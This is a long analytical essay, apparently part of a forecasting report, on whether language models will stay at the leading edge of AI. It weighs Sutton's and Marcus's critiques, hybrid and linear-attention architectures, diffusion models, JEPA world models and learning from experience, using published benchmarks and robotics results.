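### Sutton on imitation and goals

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, told Patel in *Richard Sutton* (September 2025) that a language model learns what a person would say in a situation, not what would happen if the model acted. He sees intelligence as achieving goals, and argues that predicting tokens is not a real goal because it doesn't change anything in the world. Without a goal, in his view, there is no right thing to say, so the model cannot find out that it was wrong.

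Patel replied that developers can add goals later, because pretraining gives a model enough knowledge to get some answers right and reinforcement learning can build on that. He said that a model that won gold at the mathematics olympiad seemed to have the goal of solving the problems. Sutton accepted that mathematics can provide a goal, but said that its rules are already known, while the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned from experience.

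Sutton's broader argument comes from his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", in which he argued that methods relying on human knowledge tend to lose to general methods that use growing computing power. Many people cite the essay in favor of language models because they benefit so much from scale. Sutton thinks they fit the lesson in that respect but are also a warning about it, because they depend on a finite supply of human writing. He agrees that a developer could in principle start with human knowledge and add experience, but he thinks that in practice people get attached to the knowledge and lose to those who rely on experience.

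Language models since 2024 don't fit that pattern very well, because their developers added reinforcement learning and stayed ahead. The objection that language models have no goals was fair for models that were only pretrained, but it doesn't apply to those trained for months with reinforcement learning on programming and mathematics problems.

In a narrower version of his claim, Sutton told the investment firm Sequoia Capital in 2026 that no AI system had yet learned a model of its world and then planned with it (*Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*). His former student Javed qualified this, saying that no system had done so with abstractions it had discovered for itself. Astra looks like a counterexample. When it played ARC-AGI-3, it worked out how each game behaved, wrote the rules in its own shorthand and used them to plan sequences of actions. In a separate setup where it could run code,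 it wrote one program to navigate a maze and another to check its predictions against what happened. Astra learned from the consequences of its actions, though only in tiny games, and it stored what it learned as text and code rather than in its parameters.

Sutton's argument therefore still applies to work where feedback is slow, expensive or hard to score, such as running a business or controlling a robot in an unfamiliar building. Developers can build simulations for some of this, but Sutton and Javed think a simulation always leaves out most of the world, and that people have to keep correcting it. Sequoia Capital's interviewer mentioned self-driving cars that trained largely in simulation. Javed replied that this took large teams of engineers, which is a fair point about cost but doesn't show that the method fails.

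Even Sutton doesn't seem to expect language models to lose their lead immediately. He told Sequoia Capital that they amount to perhaps a quarter of intelligence, and that he was sure they would "get a good run". He has now co-founded a company to build agents that learn from experience, so he has a commercial interest in the claim that language models will eventually be replaced.

### Learning after release

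Sutton's simplest complaint is that a language model's weights, or parameters, "never change" after release. A person gets better at a new job for months, but a model starts each new conversation with the same weights, however many times it has done the work before.

A developer could update the model's parameters after each conversation, but this tends to damage what the model already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The same parameters store many facts and skills, so changing them to fit one new example can make the model worse at unrelated tasks. Pretraining mostly avoids this by mixing many kinds of examples together.

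Some companies have found a partial solution. Cursor, which makes programming software, collects data from many users of its autocomplete model and updates the model with a large batch of it. Javed accepts this as a form of continual learning but considers it very inefficient, because one user can't teach the model something specific without their data competing with everyone else's.

The other solution is to leave the parameters unchanged and store what the model learns as text. A commenter on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* argues that a system can learn continually even if the language model inside it doesn't. The ARC-AGI-3 results support this for short tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol almost tripled its score when it could keep its earlier reasoning, and Astra learned unfamiliar games without any change to its parameters.

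Notes probably won't replace all that people learn on the job. They work well for a fact such as a customer's billing preferences, but less well for the judgment an experienced nurse or salesperson builds up over thousands of cases and can't fully put into words. A summary also leaves things out, and the model can't predict which details will matter months later.

The objection is now weaker for tasks that last hours but still stands for tasks that last months. The limitation would be a serious obstacle to replacing an experienced employee. It matters less for whether language models keep their lead, since developers release improved models every few months and can include new knowledge and practice each time. A system that learned from every interaction would start far behind and would have to improve faster than language models do.

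Researchers might also solve continual learning without abandoning language models. Sutton thinks forgetting is "totally curable". One of his proposals is to give each parameter its own learning speed, so that a new example greatly changes only a few of them. Javed thinks such methods could work for language models, but a developer would have to train a new model from scratch. That could count against the scaling claim, but not the language-model claim.

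Javed doubts that the large laboratories will try it, because a new method usually performs worse at first and they have products to sell. Their reluctance would give small companies an opening. It could also help language models keep their lead for several years, even if a better method is possible.

### Marcus on reliability

Marcus, whose 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" made him the best-known skeptic of scaling, has long argued that language models can't be trusted. He published examples of mistakes by OpenAI's early models, but Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* pointed out that later models no longer made most of them. Marcus agreed that newer models were more likely to get any given example right, but saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away. In a later interview with Big Think, he said that reasoning, planning, reliability and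 factual accuracy remained unsolved.

A claim in this form is hard to settle with evidence, because no amount of improvement can refute it if every corrected mistake counts as patching and every new one as proof of the underlying problem. A better test is to measure how often models fail at tasks of a given difficulty and how quickly that rate changes.

By that test, Marcus still has a strong point. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he objects that METR's time horizons require only a 50% success rate, which would be unacceptable in an accountant. If a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and is equally likely to fail in every hour of work, its 80% horizon would be about 5 hours, its 95% horizon about 70 minutes and its 99% horizon about 14 minutes. These figures are rough because they assume the same kind of constant error rate as LeCun's argument.

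The same calculation suggests that reliability also improves, but later than other abilities. If all these horizons doubled every four months, the 95% horizon would grow from 70 minutes to 16 hours in about 15 months. But for work in which even one failure in a thousand is unacceptable, people might have to keep checking the model's work for many years.

Language models still invent facts often enough to cause harm. In May 2026, Axios reported in *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* that giving models relevant documents had made them more accurate but had not eliminated errors. The New York Times had just found several invented or misattributed quotations in a book about AI and truth. Earlier that year, a reporter who covered AI lost his job for publishing quotations that an AI system had made up. Checking a model's output can also take as much time as the model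 saved.

Having a model answer several times and taking the most common answer helps with some mistakes. In one experiment that Arbuzov and colleagues cite, this raised accuracy on school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points. The method works when the wrong answers differ from each other, but a model that has a fact wrong will tend to repeat the same error.

Some of the problems critics identify would also affect rivals to language models. Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, argues that every task has a limit on reliability that depends on how fully the available information determines the answer. If a manager asks for a report without saying who will read it, any system has to guess who the readers are. Majumdar also argues that writing token by token makes the problem worse for language models.

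Sutskever compared language models to self-driving cars in an interview quoted in *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*. A self-driving car can look as if it does everything and still need a lot more work before it is reliable. The comparison seems right, and it suggests that businesses may take much longer to hand over important work than test scores imply, which could reduce the revenue that pays for scaling.

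Unreliability would directly threaten language models' lead only if another approach were both more reliable and equally general. Calculators and proof checkers are far more reliable than language models, but only at narrow tasks. Marcus's preferred candidate is neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and symbols.

Marcus thought Astra looked like a genuine advance. In *On Progress Toward AGI*, gleem quotes him as saying it was "extraordinarily vindicating" to see an OpenAI product build and use symbolic models of the world. He has a point, since he had argued for such models for years. But a language model built these ones, so he could be right about what AI needs even if language models stay at the leading edge of research.

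## Could another architecture replace the transformer?

Developers are unlikely to abandon the transformer completely before 2031, but some have already replaced most of its attention layers. Kimi K3, the largest model of 2026 whose parameters anyone can download, uses full attention in only 24 of its 93 layers. Designs that drop attention altogether are still either small or weak at finding exact details in long texts.

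### What attention costs

For each token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers: a query for the information needed, a key that labels the token's information, and a value that holds that information. The layer compares the newest token's query with the key of every earlier token, then adds up the values, weighting each by how well its key matches the query.

A text of n tokens therefore needs about n²/2 comparisons. That is 5 billion for 100,000 tokens and 500 billion for a million, so ten times the text needs a hundred times as many comparisons. The model also stores every key and value in a KV cache to avoid computing them again, and this cache grows in proportion to the length of the text.

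For example, IBM's Granite 4.1, which has 30 billion parameters and 64 layers of full attention, stores 256 KiB (262,144 bytes) per token, according to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*. That comes to about 26 gigabytes for 100,000 tokens. A million tokens would take 262 gigabytes, more than three H100 chips can hold, though Granite accepts only about 131,000 tokens.

Each new token also takes longer to write as the text grows. Granite's parameters require about 60 billion operations per token at any length. Attention adds roughly 105 billion operations at the 100,000th token and 1,050 billion at the millionth, so the millionth token requires almost seven times as many operations in total as the 100,000th.

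The quadratic growth in attention's computation matters more than it used to because reasoning models and agents keep many more tokens in context, as Raschka explains in *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures*. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* cites a proof that this growth is unavoidable unless a major conjecture in complexity theory is false. A more efficient program for the same calculation therefore won't help much, and a model that needs less computation has to calculate something different.

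The mildest change is to compare each token with fewer others. A sliding-window layer compares each token with only the previous few hundred or few thousand. A sparse-attention layer uses a small indexer to select which earlier tokens to read. In Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, the indexer selects at most 2,048 tokens, or about one in 490 when the text is a million tokens long. Models with only these changes are still transformers.

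### A memory that never grows

Linear attention goes further and removes the growing store. Ordinary attention passes each match between query and key through an exponential function, so the model has to keep every key. Linear attention drops the exponential and uses the plain product of the query q and each key kᵢ. The sum over earlier tokens can then be rearranged:

Σ vᵢ(kᵢ · q) = (Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ)q = Sq

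S is a fixed-size table of numbers. The model adds each new token's contribution vkᵀ to S and can then discard that token's key and value. Each token takes the same amount of work, however long the text is. State-space models such as Mamba use closely related mathematics.

In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) compare how much memory one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model needs with different types of attention. At about 32,000 tokens, standard attention needs 512 MiB, and a common version that shares keys and values needs 128 MiB. Gated DeltaNet, a recent form of linear attention, needs about 1 MiB at any length.

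The drawback is interference between memories. Suppose a layer stores the value 5 under the key (1, 0) and the value 7 under the key (0, 1). A query of (1, 0) correctly returns 5. If the layer then stores 9 under (0.6, 0.8), the same query returns 5 + 0.6 × 9, or 10.4. A memory whose keys have two numbers can hold only two entries without interference. The keys in Olmo Hybrid have 96 numbers, so each of its memories can hold 96. Gated DeltaNet uses the space better by letting old contents fade and erasing what it had stored under the current key, but the space is still limited.

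In experiments cited by Merrill and colleagues, models with a fixed-size memory struggled to copy text and recall details. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) proves that even exponentially many linear-attention layers barely make up for missing full-attention layers. Such proofs concern particular kinds of problems and don't establish how often those problems arise in ordinary work.

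A fixed-size memory also has an advantage in tracking changes. If someone hides a ball under a cup and swaps the cups a hundred times, a recurrent layer can update the ball's position after every swap. A transformer usually has to write out the steps to do this reliably. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) argues that combining recurrent and attention layers can reduce the number of steps a model has to write.

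### How well do hybrids do?

The linear attention layers in a hybrid architecture compress old text and take less compute than full attention. In the hybrids studied in *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026), they also help construct the query that full attention uses for the lookup.

The fairest large comparison so far is between Olmo Hybrid and an earlier transformer, Olmo 3. Merrill and colleagues built Olmo Hybrid to match Olmo 3 in size, training speed and most other respects, but used Gated DeltaNet in three quarters of the layers. Both models trained on roughly 6 trillion tokens. The hybrid matched Olmo 3's MMLU score with 49% fewer tokens and Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35% fewer. At the end of pretraining, the hybrid was better at mathematics but worse at code. After further training, it slightly outperformed Olmo 3 on code.

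The researchers replaced sliding-window layers with Gated DeltaNet and kept the number of full-attention layers the same. The experiment therefore shows only that Gated DeltaNet beats short windows, which is easier than beating full attention everywhere.

The long-text results also reflect two changes, the new layers and a different method of tracking token positions. On RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts, the hybrid scored 85.0 at 64,000 tokens and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. With Olmo 3's position method, the hybrid scored 76.9, so only 6 points of the 14-point lead clearly came from the new layers. With either method, the hybrid scored slightly lower than Olmo 3 at 4,000 tokens.

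Merrill and colleagues also fitted the Chinchilla formula to models of up to about a billion parameters. When they held the exponents equal, the constant B in the data term was lower for hybrids (83.7) than for transformers (94.9), which means hybrids learn more from each token. They project that a transformer would need 1.3 times as many tokens as a hybrid at a billion parameters and 1.9 times as many at 70 billion, though the second figure is a long extrapolation. For a training budget of 10^22 operations, the hybrid's predicted loss is 0.042 lower than the transformer's, but the 95% interval runs from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher.

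The same extrapolation gives a 1.7-fold saving at 70 billion parameters for a model with no attention. But loss is a poor guide to such a model because it averages over all tokens, and few of them depend on recalling an exact detail from much earlier in the text, so the model could have a low loss and still misquote a contract.

Even a twofold saving equals only about five months of growth in training computation at the rate Epoch AI estimates. That gives a company good reason to switch, but it wouldn't let a small rival with a better architecture overtake a large company that kept the old one.

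### What the leading open-weight models use

Raschka's gallery shows how differently developers have dealt with the cost of attention in 2026:

| Model | Release | Layers that mix information between tokens | KV cache per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 | February | 45 linear, 15 full attention | 30 KiB |
| DeepSeek V4 (largest version) | April | 61 compressed attention | 9.6 KiB |
| Granite 4.1 | April | 64 full attention | 256 KiB |
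| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June | 48 state-space, 12 full attention | 12 KiB |
| Kimi K3 | July | 69 linear, 24 full attention | 27 KiB |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November | 69 linear, 24 sparse attention | 33 KiB |
| GLM-5.4 | November | 78 sparse attention | 93 KiB |

Kimi K3 is essentially a larger version of a 48-billion-parameter hybrid that Moonshot released in 2025, as Raschka notes in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. At 2.8 trillion parameters, it shows that hybrids can work at a very large scale.

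Developers haven't settled on hybrids, however. The Chinese company MiniMax used linear attention in its M1 model, went back to full attention in every layer for M2.5, and then adopted sparse attention for M3. Another Chinese company, z.AI, used mostly linear layers in GLM-5.3-Flash in August, but none in the much larger GLM-5.4 three months later. DeepSeek V4 has no linear layers, but its cache is smaller than Kimi K3's because it compresses what its attention layers store. If attention keeps getting more efficient, developers will have less reason to replace it.

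Rankings don't settle the question either. In June, OpenRouter's *The Open Weight Models that Matter* (2026) ranked GLM 5.2 first among open-weight models on one broad index, with 51 points, and the hybrid Nemotron 3 Ultra second, with 48. The models also differ in size, data and reinforcement learning, any of which could explain the three-point gap.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the architectures of their leading models, so calling GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 a transformer is an inference, usually from the company's older models, its research papers, or the model's price and speed. Dubach cites a survey that found only transformers among the top ten models on each major benchmark, but its labels for the closed models are also inferences.

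Kimi K3 would probably fail Manifold's more-than-half test, because only about a quarter of its layers use attention. If a closed model at the top of the rankings has a similar design, the architecture claim is already false by that test. It seems more natural to call K3 a close relative of the transformer, since it keeps the same stack of layers and still uses attention to look up information. The claim is fairly safe if close relatives count.

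### Text diffusion, learned memory and tiny networks

Text diffusion reduces the number of times a model has to run. An ordinary model runs once for every token, so a 256-token passage takes 256 runs, while a diffusion model might fill in the whole passage in 16. The tokens still attend to one another, so the computation for attention still grows with the square of the text's length. A basic diffusion model also can't reuse stored keys and values, because any token may depend on later ones that are still changing. And a model that fills in several tokens at once can produce combinations that don't fit together, such as "New Angeles" when both "New York" and "Los Angeles" would have worked.

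Dubach reports that LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, matches Llama 3 8B, although the two were trained on different data. LLaDA also beats GPT-4o on tasks that involve reversing text. Google's Gemini Diffusion wrote 1,479 tokens a second. These results make diffusion a serious candidate for fast, cheap models, but no model that its developer describes as a diffusion model has led the general rankings.

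Google researchers have tried to give models a better long-term memory. Their Titans design, published around the start of 2025, replaces the fixed table S with a small neural network that keeps training while the model reads. For each token, the software adjusts this network so that the key produces the right value, with bigger adjustments for more surprising tokens. Old contents gradually fade. Nested Learning, which followed later in 2025, updates different parts of a model at different speeds, some after every token and others much less often. The aim is a model that can keep learning after release.

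This kind of memory needs extra computation and is still limited in size, so Titans also keeps attention for recent text. The published tests used models with roughly a billion parameters or fewer, but Kimi K3 already uses a simpler version of the idea at a far larger scale. Each update to its linear-attention memory is equivalent to one step of training on the latest token, as polymath707 points out in *Pathway to continual learning*.

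Very small recursive networks are the most radical alternative. In October 2025, a Samsung researcher published the Tiny Recursive Model, a 7-million-parameter network that did well on ARC-AGI. It applies the same two layers repeatedly, each time updating its working notes and then its draft answer. It can also solve Sudoku puzzles and mazes, but it has to be trained separately on each kind of puzzle and can't read a question in English.

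Large models can reuse layers too. GLM-5.4 runs 28 of its 78 layers twice, which gives it 106 layers' worth of processing. This saves parameters but not computation. The idea is also older than the tiny networks. Universal Transformers, from 2018, is listed in the independent writer Gwern's catalogue of attempts to fix attention.

### What protects the transformer

In a 2020 essay, Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, described a "hardware lottery" in which an idea wins because it suits the available chips and software, whether or not it is the best. Dubach argues that the transformer won this way. Older recurrent networks had to process text one step at a time during training, which left most of a graphics chip idle.

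The hardware lottery is a weaker objection to linear attention than it was to older recurrent networks, because linear attention is much better suited to the chips that run transformers. Its layers update their memory with simple additions and multiplications, so software can split the work into chunks and process them in parallel.

Software is still an obstacle. When two requests begin with the same long document, a server can reuse the keys and values it stored the first time. If only the first half of the document matches, it can reuse the first half of the cache. That doesn't work with a linear layer's memory, which blends both halves, so the server has to save copies along the way. The developers of vLLM (2026), a program for running language models, had to change the core of their caching system to handle this for Kimi K3. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026)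 describes K3's design as breaking most of the assumptions such programs rely on. LMSYS still had K3 running on the day of its release, but with help from Moonshot and NVIDIA that a university group with a promising 1-billion-parameter model wouldn't get.

The cost of a convincing test is probably a bigger barrier. Training Olmo Hybrid took around 2.5 × 10^23 operations, about a two-thousandth of the computation used for Grok 4. Results from small-scale tests often don't hold up at larger scales. Gwern mentions a 2021 comparison of transformer modifications that found smaller gains than their inventors had reported, possibly because the inventors had tuned their own versions more carefully. A laboratory that uses a new design for a full-size training run could fall months behind competitors if the design fails.

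Converting an existing transformer is cheaper than training a new model from scratch. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) turns a trained transformer into a hybrid by replacing some of its attention layers, with a follow-up in *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026). The main difficulty is choosing which attention layers to keep. There are about 10.5 million ways to keep 8 layers out of 32, and replacing a critical layer can damage the model's recall. Conversion makes new designs easier to test, but it favors companies that already have the best transformers.

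The transformer is also easy to modify one part at a time. Most large models now use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many small networks. Kimi K3, for example, activates 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token. Developers adopted this design without giving up attention, and many are now adopting linear layers in the same way. In mid-2023 Gwern concluded that no variant had replaced the standard transformer outside a few niches. Some hybrids have since done so, but no model without any attention has.

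### The May 2026 debate

On May 5, 2026, four researchers in San Francisco debated whether another architecture could replace the transformer, with the winner chosen by audience applause. Łukasz Kaiser, who co-invented the transformer and later worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, defended it. His opponents were Llion Jones, another co-inventor and now chief technology officer of Sakana AI; Mathias Lechner, chief technology officer of Liquid AI; and Adrian Kosowski, chief scientist of Pathway.

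The debate was also a promotion. Pathway organized it, and the company's chief executive was one of the two moderators. Pathway's announcement, *Transformers vs. Post-Transformers* (2026), cited a Wall Street Journal prediction that post-transformers would "rule AI" in 2026 and promised to make it come true. Applause is very little evidence of which architecture is better, especially with three speakers on one side.

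A co-inventor of the transformer now runs research aimed at replacing it, but the challengers' products are less radical than billed. A model that Liquid AI released in October uses attention in 11 of its 24 layers. Kosowski's architecture, Dragon Hatchling, is a bigger departure from the transformer, but its published tests stopped at about a billion parameters and compared it with GPT-2, a model from 2019.

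### What a replacement would mean for language models

In most cases, replacing the transformer would not undermine the claim that language models will stay at the leading edge, because hybrids and diffusion models still learn from text. A design that could read a million tokens with as little compute as 100,000 would probably extend language models' lead, because it would let them reason for longer and work with whole archives. Even a model that kept learning after its release would most likely start with pretraining on text, because no other source of broad knowledge is as convenient.

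A new architecture would cast doubt on the claim that large language models will stay at the leading edge only if it made pretraining on text unnecessary. So far, the tiny networks have worked without that pretraining only on puzzles.

A new architecture is a bigger threat to the scaling claim. Hybrids are already in use, so wider use of them counts as scaling under the rule adopted earlier. If a design that nobody uses yet produced most of the progress by 2031, that progress would not count. Dubach quotes Sam Altman as betting that there is another architecture to find that would improve on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on recurrent networks. If someone found it in time, the architecture claim would fail and the scaling claim probably would too, but OpenAI could still be selling a large language model.

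## Could world models or learning from experience take the lead?

World models and systems that learn mainly from experience are unlikely to lead AI research within three to five years, though either could take the lead in robotics sooner. Their best results so far are in moving objects around a table and playing games. Neither approach has produced anything like the broad knowledge that language models get from text. The laboratories with the best language models already use parts of both.

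### How a JEPA plans

LeCun's alternative to the language model is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It predicts an abstract description of what will happen next, rather than a word or a picture. Suppose a robot has to push a block to a marked spot:

1. An encoder network turns the camera image into a list of numbers that describes the scene. It does the same for a picture of the goal.
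2. A predictor network takes the current list and a possible action, and predicts what the list will be afterwards. Feeding each prediction back in gives the result of a whole sequence of actions.
3. The software measures the distance between the final predicted list and the goal's list.
4. It tries many random sequences of actions, keeps the ones that end closest to the goal, generates new sequences similar to those, and repeats.
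5. The robot carries out the plan or the first part of it, takes a new picture, and plans again.

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes a small JEPA that LeCun helped to develop. The model represents each image as 192 numbers. In each round of planning, it predicts the outcomes of 300 action sequences and keeps the best 30. Over 30 rounds, it evaluates 9,000 sequences before the simulated robot moves.

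A JEPA can ignore details that nobody could predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. Maes and colleagues found some evidence that this helps. When they also trained their model to reconstruct images, its success rate at pushing a block fell from 96% to 86%.

The main difficulty in training is called collapse. If the encoder gives every image the same list of numbers, the predictor is always right and the model is useless. Maes and colleagues prevent this by minimizing

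prediction error + λ × penalty

The penalty grows when the lists for different images don't spread out in a bell-shaped cloud, and λ sets the penalty's weight. An earlier method that also trained the whole system from raw images needed seven terms and was much harder to tune.

### What JEPAs have achieved

The largest published test of the idea came from Meta while LeCun still worked there. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter encoder on more than 1 million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip and had the model predict an abstract description of what was hidden. This taught the model how things move, but not what a robot's actions do, so they then trained a 300-million-parameter predictor on 62 hours of robot recordings, including failed attempts. In a laboratory it had never seen, the resulting system could pick up a cup and put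 it somewhere else.

V-JEPA 2 also beat systems that use language models at predicting what a person in a kitchen would do one second later. The correct action was among its top five predictions 39.7% of the time, averaged over types of action, compared with 27.6% for the previous best system, which had 8 billion parameters. Its accuracy fell when it predicted further ahead.

LeWorldModel, published in March 2026, is far smaller. It has 15 million parameters and trains on one GPU in a few hours, using 10,000 to 20,000 recorded episodes for each task. Gao and Xu (2026), in *Fast LeWorldModel*, list its success rates on four simulated tasks beside those of DINO-WM, a world model whose encoder other researchers had pretrained on about 124 million images, and their own improved version:

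| Task | LeWorldModel | DINO-WM | Fast LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go through a door to a target | 87% | 100% | 98% |
| Move a two-jointed arm into position | 86% | 79% | 88% |
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 96% | 74% | 96% |
| Move a cube with a robot arm | 74% | 86% | 80% |

LeWorldModel planned in less than a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. But the tasks were very short. The researchers took each goal from a point 25 time steps later in the same recording, so one plan was just long enough to reach it. The model also did worst, relative to its rivals, on the simplest task.

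World models accumulate errors, as LeCun says language models do, because each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction. Gao and Xu reduced the problem by predicting each future state directly from the present state and the actions in between. This raised the average success rate from 85.8% to 90.5% and halved the planning time.

There is little evidence that JEPAs improve with scale. Increasing V-JEPA 2's encoder from 300 million to 1 billion parameters added 1.5 points to its average score on six recognition tests, and training on 11 times as many videos added 1 point. LeWorldModel scored 87% with a larger predictor and 96% with the standard one, though a bigger dataset might have changed that. Nobody has published a JEPA scaling law that would justify a billion-dollar training run.

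LeCun's group is still adding basic abilities. In November 2026, he and two colleagues released a preprint on how to work out what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Infobae's *Más allá de ChatGPT* (2026) illustrates the method with a boat pushed off course by an unknown current. If the boat ended up 2 kilometers further south than the model predicted, the model can apply the same drift to its prediction for another heading. In four simulators, the share of variation that the predictions explained rose from 38–46% to 86–96%. The method needs no retraining, but it works only under certain physical and mathematical conditions.

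### Models that generate worlds

Other developers want their world models to produce pictures. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, turns a written description into a scene that people can explore for a few minutes. PAN 2, released by a university in Abu Dhabi in November 2026, takes an opening scene and a written action and generates a video of the result. According to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026), PAN 2 first predicts changes in an abstract description and then draws them, so there is no sharp boundary between models that produce pictures and JEPA.

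Generated video lets people see what the model predicts, and it can serve as a practice ground for other AI systems, but producing it takes a lot of computation. Assran and colleagues tried planning with Cosmos, an Nvidia video generator trained on 20 million hours of video. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds on the same type of chip. At those speeds, a pick-and-place task of 18 actions would take 72 minutes with Cosmos and about five with V-JEPA 2. Cosmos never completed a pick-and-place task, while V-JEPA 2 succeeded 80% of the time with a cup and 50% with a box. This is good evidence for LeCun's side of the argument. However, the researchers knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with Cosmos, so others may find a better way to use it.

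AMI Labs, which LeCun founded after leaving Meta, promotes JEPA as structurally better than generative world models, as in 雷峰网's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺*. But the most impressive world-model agent so far, Dreamer 4, generates video. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained the 2-billion-parameter agent on 2,541 hours of people playing Minecraft. It first learned to predict the game's next frames from the player's mouse and keyboard actions. It then learned to imitate the players, and finally practiced by reinforcement learning inside its own simulation, without playing the real game.

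The researchers then had the agent play 1,000 hour-long games. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. An experienced person takes about 20 minutes to find one, using about 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to find a diamond after learning purely from recordings, but it had help with planning from a fixed list of prompts that set which item to go for next.

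People could also play inside the simulation. They completed 14 of 16 test tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best rival simulation. But the model keeps track of only the last 9.6 seconds. Hafner and colleagues say that Genie 3 and similar models cover far more varied scenes but still struggle with the exact physics of objects.

World models might acquire broad knowledge from video that doesn't record anyone's actions. With the player's actions labeled for only 100 of its 2,541 hours of Minecraft video, Dreamer 4 got most of the benefit of having them all labeled. It also learned how actions worked in parts of the game it had seen only in unlabeled video. Hafner and colleagues tested this only in Minecraft, but if the result holds for the real world, developers could use web video, which rarely comes with a record of actions, as they now use web text.

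### The case for learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo at Google DeepMind, proposed another research program with Sutton in an April 2025 essay, "Welcome to the Era of Experience". They argue that developers have nearly used up the best human data in fields such as mathematics and programming, and that imitating people can't produce discoveries that no person has made. An agent that learns from its own actions gets new data as long as it keeps acting, and the data improve as the agent improves.

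Unlike existing language models, such an agent would learn continuously for months or years instead of starting afresh with each conversation. It would also judge its actions by measured results rather than by whether a person approved of them. For example, a health assistant could track someone's sleep and heart rate for a year, try different advice, and learn what worked for that person. The user would choose which results mattered. The agent could also reason in ways that don't resemble human language, using a world model to predict the effects of its actions. The two research programs therefore overlap a lot.

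Games provide the best evidence. AlphaGo Zero learned Go only by playing itself, and won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, even though that version had first learned from human games. An earlier Dreamer agent learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without human data, according to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). Every copy the researchers trained found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of non-stop play at normal speed.

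Silver and Sutton also point to AlphaProof, the mathematics system described earlier. It started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by practicing. But AlphaProof contains a language model, so the example supports their case less than it seems to.

In all these cases, the system could practice very quickly and find out for certain whether it had succeeded. Ordinary work is different. If an agent runs a shop and needs a month to find out whether a price change worked, it gets 12 results a year. Ten thousand shops would provide 120,000 results a year, as many as a language model gets from 16 attempts at each of 7,500 mathematics problems. The shops' results would also be much noisier, since sales depend on the weather and competitors as well as prices.

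Nobody has publicly shown a general agent that learns from experience for months in the real world. Existing language models learn from experience in a limited sense, through reinforcement learning on problems that people have chosen, and they stop learning when training ends. If more experience turns out to be what AI systems need, companies with millions of customers will be able to collect far more of it than a start-up can.

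### Robots as a test case

If world models have an advantage anywhere, it should be in robotics. Their main competitors there are vision-language-action models, which are robot controllers built on language models. These learn from recordings of people operating robots, so they copy what a person would do, whereas a world-model planner compares the predicted results of different actions.

Pretraining on language and images helps these controllers handle unfamiliar requests. Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) succeeded at 62% of tasks in unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for its predecessor. In 2025, the start-up Physical Intelligence showed its π0.5 controller cleaning kitchens and bedrooms in homes where it had not trained.

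LeCun argues that the approach has failed. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams, but robots still can't do many chores that a ten-year-old can do without training (金融界, *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制*, 2026).

The V-JEPA 2 experiments seem to support him. Assran and colleagues compared their planner with Octo, a vision-language-action model from 2024. Both ran on robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data, with 10 attempts at each task in each laboratory:

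| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

However, Octo is a poor stand-in for modern controllers built on language models. It is a small network that learned mostly from robot recordings, and in this test it received pictures of the goal instead of instructions in words. The results are also noisy. V-JEPA 2 did better at picking up and placing a box than at just grasping one, even though the longer task includes a grasp.

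V-JEPA 2 also had human help. For the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers broke the task into steps for both systems by giving them pictures of the object in the gripper and then near its destination. They also tried several camera positions by hand until one worked.

The Minecraft experiments provide a better comparison. Hafner and colleagues turned Gemma 3, one of Google's language models that can read images, into a controller by training it on recordings of the game. It made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games, compared with 29% for Dreamer 4. Dreamer 4 also practiced in its simulation, but its world model still beat Gemma 3 when both only imitated the recorded players. For this game, learning to predict video of it was better preparation than training on much of the web. But Gemma 3 still did much better than a network trained from scratch, so its training on text and images helped too.

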